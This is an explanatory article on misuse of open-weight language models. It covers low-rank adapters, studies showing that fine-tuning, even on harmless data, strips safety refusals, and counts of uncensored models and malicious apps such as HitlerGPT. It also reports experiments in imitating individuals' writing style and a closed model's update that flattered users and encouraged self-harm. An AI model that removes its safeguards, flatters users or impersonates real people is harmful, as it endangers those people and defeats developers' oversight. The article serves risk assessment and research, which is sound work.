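# Misuse of fine-tuned and personalised open-weight language models

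## Open weights, fine-tuning and personalised models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers that store what it has learned from its training text, and a large model has many billions of them. A developer can keep a model closed by holding the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has put on the internet for anyone to download and run.

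Anyone who has the weights can change them. With some extra training, a general model can specialise in contract law or write like a particular person. Most reasons for doing this are ordinary, but the same steps can produce a model that imitates somebody without their consent, writes propaganda or pornography in their voice, or helps with chemistry requests that the original model would have refused.

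### What the developer gives up

Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most developers publish the weights without the training data or training code, and some attach restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

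Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can log them, put a filter in front of the model, close an abuser's account or, as a last resort, switch the model off. The developer can do none of this once the weights are published and users run the model themselves. A filter is a program separate from the model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call it trivial for a user who holds the weights to disable one. The model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove that behaviour too.

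A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face could delete the file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that deletion is a real obstacle for many casual users. But people would keep the copies they already have, and any of them could upload the model somewhere else.

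Open and closed models differ less sharply in how well they can be monitored than in whether they can be recalled. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people run open models on rented computers, and that some of the companies renting them out specialise in hosting models and know which ones their customers use. A developer could in principle arrange some monitoring with those hosts, but nobody else sees a model running on someone's own machine. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them on the provider's servers, which some providers allow customers to do.

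### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more likely. It repeats this many times. Training on medical notes makes the model better at medical notes, while training on one person's emails shifts it towards that person's vocabulary, sentence length and favourite subjects. The result is a derivative, a model made from another model.

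Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of computation and storage. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, so each fully fine-tuned version requires training and storing another 175 billion numbers. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation and storage. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour.

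The saving comes from how the adapter represents the correction. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning would look for a correction of the same size. Low-rank adaptation builds the correction out of two thin matrices, $A$ with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, so that an input $x$ now gives

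$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

$A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, which is the adapter's rank, and $B$ expands those 16 to 4,096 again. Together the two matrices hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original matrix. For a square matrix with $n$ rows and an adapter of rank $r$, the fraction is $2r/n$, so it is smaller for bigger matrices and lower ranks. An adapter also need not cover every matrix in the model.

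A correction of rank 16 can't express every possible change to $W$, but the method rests on the assumption that it doesn't have to. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) traces this assumption to a hypothesis that very large models have far more parameters than a new task needs to adjust. In the original experiments, *LoRA* reports results as good as full fine-tuning or better on four models, including GPT-3. For GPT-3, the number of trained parameters fell by a factor of up to 10,000, but the graphics-card memory needed for training fell only by a factor of about three, because the computer still has to hold and run the whole frozen model while it trains the adapter.

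*BaLoRA* (2026), a recent refinement of the method, describes the usual procedure as starting training with $B$ set to zero, so that the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, its maker can keep the adapter as a separate small file, which is easy to share but works only when loaded alongside a copy of the right base model. Alternatively, they can add $BA$ to $W$ and save the sum, which has the same dimensions as $W$ and runs at the same speed. The merged model works alone, and nobody can tell from its size or layout that it was altered.

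Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. The compressed model can run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality.

A model can also imitate someone without any extra training if a user includes samples of that person's writing in the prompt and asks for more in the same style. This doesn't change the weights, so the user has to supply the samples again in every new conversation. The samples also take up part of the limited text a model can read at once, and on a closed model the provider can see them. Fine-tuning stores the style in the weights, so the maker can share the model with people who have never seen the samples. Because prompting also works on closed models, a convincing imitation is not in itself evidence that anyone used an open-weight model.

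A personalised model here is one adapted, by either route, to write or answer as one particular person would, whoever is using it. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) uses the word differently, for a model that learns the tastes and values of its user.

### How close open models are to closed ones

How much a bad actor gains from open weights depends partly on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

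These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. They also don't predict when an open model will match the current closed leader. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier, but by December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached all these scores earlier with models they keep private.

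Other measurements give similar results. The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That is a lag of six to seven months, though they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

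Running an open model only three months behind the best takes more than a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at up to a year for models that fit on a consumer graphics card, based on a finding from August 2025. The largest open models need far more hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, that serving and fine-tuning these models takes enough computing power and skill to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which people who could not have done the work themselves can then download.

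### Three imagined misuses

*PersonaMark* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) proposes a watermark that lets a model's owner tell which user's account produced a text, and it opens with examples of the main worries about personalised and specialist models. A model trained to act as a famous host could entertain people, but somebody could also use it to campaign for a politician (Donald Trump, in the paper's example) or to generate pornography. A pharmaceutical company that specialises in drugs for mental illness might train drug-discovery models on its confidential data, and someone could use those models to produce new psychoactive drugs illegally.

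These are hypothetical examples, not incidents. Zhang and colleagues write that such things could happen and describe no case in which one did.

The paper's setting isn't quite the open-weight one, either. It assumes that the company keeps the model on its own servers and that the wrongdoer can only send it requests through a limited number of accounts. The company therefore has logs and can close accounts, and a watermark gives it another way to find the culprit. If the host's model is instead a file on a hosting site, there may be no account to find. The paper does mention leaks, which threaten the drug company most because its model is valuable for knowledge that outsiders lack. The host's style is already public, and a stranger with enough recordings could make a rival imitation without stealing anything.

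### Marginal risk

Malicious people could write fake speeches and pornographic stories long before language models existed. So the useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. They don't discuss the famous host, but that example shows what each step involves.

1. Identify the threat: who would do it, with what resources, and how. A lone fan and a state-funded propaganda office would use an imitation of the host quite differently.
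2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Human impressionists and ghostwriters can already put words in the host's mouth, and so can a closed chatbot with a few transcripts in its prompt.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as social networks' rules against impersonation, or the host's own ability to issue a denial.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this. Perhaps the imitation is more convincing, or cheaper at scale, or perhaps it escapes a refusal that a closed model would have given.
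5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly the models will improve.

Most arguments lack enough evidence at step 4. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that those studies alone don't show that open models increase the risk, though the gaps don't make the studies wrong.

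The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because a shared image model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people with no skill make images that previously took skill with photo-editing software. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models.

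The judgement about software dates from February 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. This was research rather than criminal use, and writing an attack from a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw. Still, anyone repeating the low estimate today would need to redo the assessment.

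If the baseline is whatever is already available, every new release can pass by adding only a little risk while total risk keeps rising, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. The framework also leaves out benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so finding some marginal risk doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. Open models that surpass the closed frontier need the most, and those well below it need only light measures. Ranking models by capability makes sense for chemistry or hacking but seems a worse fit for impersonation, where a modest model trained on the target's writing may do more harm than a much more capable one that wasn't.

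### Why people want open and personal models

Privacy is probably the strongest reason to use open weights, especially for personal models. Training a model on somebody's letters, diaries or work emails through a closed provider requires sending those documents to the provider. With open weights, the model can be both trained and used on a home computer. Hospitals and banks have similar privacy concerns, since law or professional duty may forbid them to share their records with an outside company. Kapoor and colleagues note that local fine-tuning lets an organisation adapt a model to its own data without sending that data elsewhere.

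Open models also serve uses that no company would find profitable. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists legal drafting and medical note-taking among the tasks for which people fine-tune open models.

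Researchers need open weights partly because closed providers regularly retire their models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. Some studies also require a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite work that simulates how people behave online, including toxic speech. Tracing the sources of a model's biases, however, requires the training data as well as the weights, and developers seldom publish that data.

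Zhang and colleagues mention two kinds of model that imitate a particular person or character. One is a digital "twin" that answers messages while its owner is away, and the other is a character from a novel or television that people enjoy talking to. Kirk and colleagues expect models fitted to their users to save effort, give more useful answers and leave people with more control over how the model behaves. They also list risks to those users, such as over-reliance on the model and the reinforcement of their existing biases. A twin trained on its owner's emails is about as benign as a personalised model gets, but somebody else who had the emails could train one in the same way.

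## How altered models are copied and spread

Developers release open-weight models by posting the files on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other people download the files, alter the model and upload the result under their own names. Others compress those uploads to run on home computers, and programmers build the compressed versions into applications. Much of this is routine, but uncensored models spread in the same way. Their makers have deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some other altered models refuse less than the original, although nobody intended this.

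### Weakening safeguards by accident

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through changes to the same weights as the rest of its training, so later fine-tuning for any purpose can disturb its refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on Meta's open Llama-2-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the team's own summary, reports that a very small amount of harmful training data overrode many of the safeguards in both models. More surprisingly, the models also answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets that researchers use to improve general ability, though the effect was smaller.

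*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect for two models trained on maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it for models that take speech as input. After harmless fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from Kimi-Audio, one of these speech models, succeeded 53 percentage points more often on a standard test. Its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points, so a general loss of ability does not fully explain the increase.

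In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of alteration, some malicious and some harmless, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each kind of alteration, they kept the version with the most harmful answers among those that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model's most harmful version scored above 0.74. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, malicious alterations averaged 0.85 and harmless fine-tuning averaged 0.35. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to alter.

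The figure of 0.35 probably overstates what an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. Someone fine-tuning a model on their own documents isn't looking for the worst outcome. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against alteration, but most of these did little better than the original. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unhardened model.

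Models that people publish show a less regular pattern. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small models with the official chat versions. On a 100-point safety scale, eight models in the Llama group lost 4.9 points on average, while four Qwen derivatives gained 0.7. Han and Takahashi describe the overall pattern as "not a uniform safety collapse". Results also varied widely within the Qwen group. One derivative lost 13 points and another gained 18, but the one that gained also refused far more harmless requests, so it had become more reluctant in general. The eight Llama models include the raw model that Meta used to make the chat version, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points.

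Han and Takahashi chose their models by hand and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that harmfulness scores varied even between versions whose training differed only in the random starting point.

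Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore weaken safeguards badly, but it doesn't always. Someone who trains a digital twin on their own emails could unknowingly publish a model that refuses less than the original. It is unclear how likely this is, because these experiments used other kinds of text.

### Two counts of uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces models that people altered on purpose. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, each made up of the page and files for a single upload. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies.

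At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Together, the accounts published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Much of the supply is therefore well below the best open models in ability.

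Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. They collected 17,104 models by searching for suggestive words and the names of well-known models. Since the descriptions were often incomplete, they mapped which models came from which, and which datasets each was trained on. They then trained a classifier to use these links to infer whether a model was uncensored. For example, a model with an uncensored parent and toxic training data is probably uncensored.

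| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Candidates | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other uncensored models | 2,951 | 3,471 originals and 547 merged models |
| Check on the labels | 84 models tested | None |

The gap between 3,471 and 11,598 overstates how much the studies differ, because the larger total includes compressed copies. The studies also define an uncensored model differently. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if somebody intentionally changed its safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content, so their total includes base models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the French company Mistral AI.

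The wider definition is reasonable for measuring how easily someone can find a permissive model, but not for counting how many times people have removed safeguards, because it includes models that were already permissive. Hossain and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, a harmfulness score of 0.64 before they altered it. The sellers of WormGPT, a malicious chatbot advertised on underground forums, claimed that it ran on GPT-J, an old general-purpose base model.

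Both counts are uncertain because 10a Labs ran one AI classifier, GPT-5, once and didn't compare its labels with human judgements. The classifier's precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it found) are therefore unknown. If GPT-5 tended to mistake ordinary role-play models for uncensored ones, the total would be too high, and readers couldn't tell from the study.

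Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for a group of ordinary models. The researchers concluded that all 84 labels were right. This is encouraging, but the 84 models were less than 1% of the total and weren't a simple random sample. The researchers took 12 models from each of four production methods and added the models those were made from. Even if a random sample of 84 contained no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3.5%, or about 400 models. The classifier has also made known mistakes, such as labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored although Meta had given it safety training. That model's description includes a warning about unpredictable output.

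### Compression and copying

Compressing other people's models is an ordinary service. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025 and found that three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year.

Most of the people who compress uncensored models did not make the originals. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts making compressed copies and reports that only 24% of makers also made copies. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varied. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original.

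Three accounts produced 52% of all the copies. The largest made 2,905 with a partly automated process and takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind and seems to include uncensored ones only incidentally. Companies also use these accounts' work indirectly. One commercial chat service paid a hobbyist to make an uncensored model, and volunteers then uploaded 73 converted copies of it.

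### Why deletion leaves the copies

A compressed copy has its own version of all the weights, so it keeps working after the upload it was made from disappears. Copies are also spread across different accounts, file formats and sites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 (33%) of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, which 10a Labs did not search, so its figures leave out some of the copying.

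Copies of a released model can appear within hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2 and soon deleted it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site. WizardLM 2 was untested rather than uncensored, but copies of an uncensored model also remain available after the original is deleted.

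More recently, the second-largest copying account in the 10a Labs study disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies, after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as downstream copies, but does not say how many a user could still download. Three accounts made half the copies, so losing one might noticeably slow the supply of new copies.

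### From copies to applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%; 92 applications offered sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. There was no harmless category, so a tool for summarising private documents would count as ambiguous if it used an uncensored model.

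Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two reviewers read 1,045 GitHub repositories, found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the rest seemed benign to the reviewers. The two studies used different dates, search terms and definitions of malice, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many such applications are malicious in general.

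One of the 14, HitlerGPT, is a personalised model. Its maker took a base model with 410 million weights and trained an adapter on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. When Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, it answered nearly all of them, while two ordinary chat models refused over 90%. The test shows that a very small model will produce this material, but not what the fine-tuning contributed, because Lin and colleagues left the base model, which they also class as uncensored, out of the comparison.

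One uncensored model that is easy to install may lead to more applications than hundreds of obscure uploads. In the 10a Labs data, programmers created about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the new tool multiplied the supply of originals. 10a Labs links the rise to a popular program that installs a model with a single command. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions this program, and one family of uncensored models, available through it by default, powers 30% of them. The evidence for this link is only a correlation in time.

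### What downloads and uploads can show

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each uncensored model in their study, or about 179 million in all. But seven general-purpose models from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of that total. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone had more than 19 million downloads. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, and Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies for real usage". According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only check a file without fetching it. Someone who copies a whole repository of compressed files adds several downloads at once. The figures can also count the same user more than once, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Longpre and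 colleagues used internal records to count each user at most once a day for each model, but still found that outdated software keeps downloading old models without using them. That could inflate the figures for EleutherAI's models, which are among the oldest on Lin and colleagues' list.

Download counts can also understate use. An application may serve thousands of people from one downloaded file, and Hugging Face's figures don't include copies from other sites or from a friend's disk.

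Upload counts are an even weaker guide. More than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face fell below Longpre and colleagues' threshold of 200 downloads, and these models together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. If uncensored models follow the same pattern, many of the 3,471 originals have almost no users. The 1,643 applications don't look very popular either. GitHub users had given them about 11,600 stars (bookmarks for projects they like) in total, or around seven each.

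Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found that 32 of 16,106 listings concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to run such a model at home instead of paying for a commercial criminal chatbot. The listings are evidence of interest rather than of completed crimes. They also suggest that some of these users would otherwise have bought a similar service. If so, the free model saves them money, which adds less risk than giving them a new ability would.

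## Imitating a particular person's writing

Fine-tuning can also make a model sound like a particular person, as the maker of HitlerGPT tried to do. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) mentions earlier cases of people imitating each other's writing, including medieval political forgeries, literary hoaxes and recent criminal cases involving digital messages, and points out that until recently only a human could do it. An impostor with a language model can do it without being good at imitating style if they have enough of the victim's writing, and many people have posted plenty online.

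### What a model learns from someone's text

A model fine-tuned on one person's writing picks up their vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation, greetings and sign-offs, and how quickly they get to the point.

Panza (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) is a writing assistant that fine-tunes a small open-weight model on its user's sent emails to imitate their writing, and it can run on the user's own computer. In one comparison, the researchers prompted two models for an email telling two people that the user was free in the afternoons next week, except on Monday and Friday. The unaltered model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote a long email that began with the hope that it found its readers well. A version trained on the emails of Tana, an employee of the energy company Enron, wrote only a sentence giving the dates and a question about what time would suit.

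A model that imitates a person's style can still get facts wrong. The researchers also asked for an email proposing a meeting and saying that the user would be in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday. The version trained on the writing of another employee, Sara, produced a brief, natural-sounding message saying that she would be out of the office on Friday. Fine-tuning makes the model favour words that the person would probably write, whether or not they are true this time.

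Panza can partly make up for this by searching the user's old emails for relevant ones and adding them to the prompt. That can supply an address or the date of a trip if the user once wrote it in an email.

A person's judgement is harder to recover from text than their style, because emails record what somebody decided and often leave out why. The model doesn't have the person's intentions either. When an impostor uses it to write in a victim's style, the impostor decides what the email is for.

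### The Panza experiments

Nicolicioiu and colleagues used between 150 and 742 emails from each of nine people. Four were Enron employees, whose emails a US regulator had made public, and five were volunteers. The researchers trained on 80% of each person's emails and kept the rest for testing.

They relied mainly on two automatic scores. BLEU measures how many runs of up to four words a generated email shares with the email the person really wrote. MAUVE compares all the generated emails with all the real ones, and is near 1 when the two sets look statistically alike. For five of the people, the unaltered Llama model had MAUVE scores below 0.01, and full fine-tuning raised them to between 0.76 and 1.00. BLEU rose less, from 0.08–0.14 to 0.17–0.28.

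The researchers then compared each model's emails with those of the other people. A model's MAUVE score was between 0.6 and 1.0 for the person whose emails it was trained on and close to zero for everyone else, while BLEU hardly depended on whose emails the model was trained on. MAUVE therefore seems to measure style, and BLEU mostly measures whether the email has the right content. The test sets were small, though, and one volunteer's had only about 30 emails, which allows only a rough comparison of two distributions.

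Across seven people, models trained on only 25 emails reached about 90% of the BLEU score and 85% of the MAUVE score of models trained on the full collections. BLEU levelled off at about 75 to 100 emails, but MAUVE was still improving.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, two volunteers' entire training sets in the prompt. Its MAUVE scores were below 0.01, compared with 0.96 and 0.93 for Panza, but its BLEU scores were only somewhat lower than Panza's, so the emails had roughly the right content and the wrong style. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better with the same prompt.

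The scores don't measure whether the imitations would fool anyone, so the researchers also asked people who knew the imitated writers to judge emails. Each evaluator read 20 emails, five from each of four sources, and marked each one as suspicious or as something the writer would have written. The paper describes three pairs of volunteers, but its results cover five writers.

| Source of the email | Judged credible | Share |
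|---|---|---|
| The real author | 19 of 25 | 76% |
| Model trained on most of the author's emails | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Model trained on 75 of the author's emails | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning | 9 of 25 | 36% |

The 68% acceptance rate for the models trained on 75 emails is best compared with the rate for real emails, of which acquaintances accepted only 76%. The difference is two emails out of 25. With such a small sample, the models' true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%, even if each judgement were independent of the others. Results also varied between authors. One evaluator rejected all five emails from the model with more training data, and two evaluators rejected none.

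The test was harder than real life in one way, because the evaluators knew that a computer had written some of the emails. It was easier in other ways. The models worked from summaries of real emails, which gave them a believable reason for writing and the right names and dates, details an impostor would have to invent. The volunteers could also clean up the models' output before anybody judged it, and nobody could write back with a question.

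In a separate test, three groups of four people tried to match emails to the models that had written them. Two members of each group had each trained a model on their own emails, and everyone in the group knew them both. The other options were a model trained on the emails of Jeff, an Enron employee none of them knew, and the unaltered Llama model. The participants recognised the two friends' models about 64% of the time. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare this with 25% for guessing among four models, but the participants usually recognised Jeff's model (78%) and Llama (87%), and someone who has ruled those two out has a 50% chance of guessing right. In one group, the scores for the two friends were 54% and 45%. The friends' models seem to have been easy to tell apart from the stranger's, but not always from each other.

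*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises *IMPersona*, an experiment in which models imitating participants chatted with the participants' acquaintances. Putting samples of a participant's text messages in the prompt worked poorly, even with large models. Fine-tuning on the messages worked better, but the conversations sometimes didn't flow.

### Everyday writers and famous authors

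The largest test of imitating ordinary people's styles had less alarming results. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) collected writing by 400 people: journalists, Enron employees, bloggers and Reddit users. They gave six language models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for a new text in that style. They then compared the imitation with the original using a separate program they had trained to judge whether two texts have the same author. This program was right 88–91% of the time on pairs of human texts.

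The table shows the share of imitations that the program attributed to the real author. The ranges show how this share varied across language models. Wang and colleagues ran the version without samples on only four of the models.

| | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

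The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the models scored almost as well when given none of the journalist's writing. The program probably identifies writers partly by their subjects, and the summary reveals the subject.

The samples made more difference to emails. A second program picked likely authors from the 150 Enron employees. For emails written by Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, the program's top five guesses included the imitated employee 62% of the time when Gemma was given samples and 27% when it was not. Imitations of blog and forum posts, where people write more idiosyncratically, were much less convincing. Providing up to ten samples instead of two hardly changed the results.

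Wang and colleagues chose not to fine-tune any models, reasoning that most users don't and that most people can supply only a few writing samples. They also used no human judges. Their study therefore shows the limits of prompting with 2024 and 2025 models, and doesn't contradict Panza.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make AI models imitate an author's style. They asked writers from leading US creative writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and gave AI models the same task. Readers then chose whether a human passage or an AI passage was closer to the author's style, without knowing which was which.

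When the models were given only a prompt with instructions and examples, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After that, the experts chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, and 516 other college-educated readers chose it about 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models did better than the human writers for 29 of the 30 authors. Authors with more published text weren't noticeably easier to imitate. The typical cost was $81 per author.

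The fine-tuned model was compared only with other imitators, though, never with Atwood or Rushdie themselves. It wrote better pastiche than trained writers did, but that doesn't show that it could fool someone who knew an author's work well. ChatGPT is also a closed model, and when the researchers tried an open one, Llama 3.1, it followed long instructions badly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said that the value of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it.

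Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the choice of model, since it produced much better imitations than prompting did in *Panza*, *IMPersona* and the study of famous authors. But those studies used email, chat and literary prose. None fine-tuned a model on an ordinary person's blog or forum posts, which Wang and colleagues found hardest to imitate.

### Why "digital twin" misleads

Companies and some researchers call a personalised model a digital twin. Engineers use that term for a computer model of a machine, such as a turbine, that continuously receives sensor readings and makes predictions they can check. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that no current model of a person deserves the name. They consider three possible meanings of the term.

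At a minimum, a twin has to produce what the person would plausibly say, well enough that people who know the person can't tell the difference. Annoni and colleagues think models fail to meet even this standard. Their main evidence is an experiment by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten questions and a model fine-tuned on his writings answered each one four times. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably tell his answers from the model's. But the experiment tested only one philosopher, on the subject he knew best. In the Panza test, acquaintances accepted imitated emails almost as often as real ones, so models may already come close to the standard for short everyday messages.

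A second reading requires the model to have roughly the information the person has, and to act on consistent beliefs and values at work, at home and among friends. Annoni and colleagues use the example of a model trained on the philosophical writings of Derek Parfit, who was also a keen photographer. The model might guess correctly that Parfit liked photography, but it would be relying on what similar people liked rather than on anything in his own life. Even a model that imitated style better would lack the person's tone of voice, unspoken thoughts and most of their memories, because these never get into the training text. It would also miss later changes of mind until somebody trained it again.

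The third reading requires conscious experience like the person's own, which Annoni and colleagues say that current models almost certainly lack.

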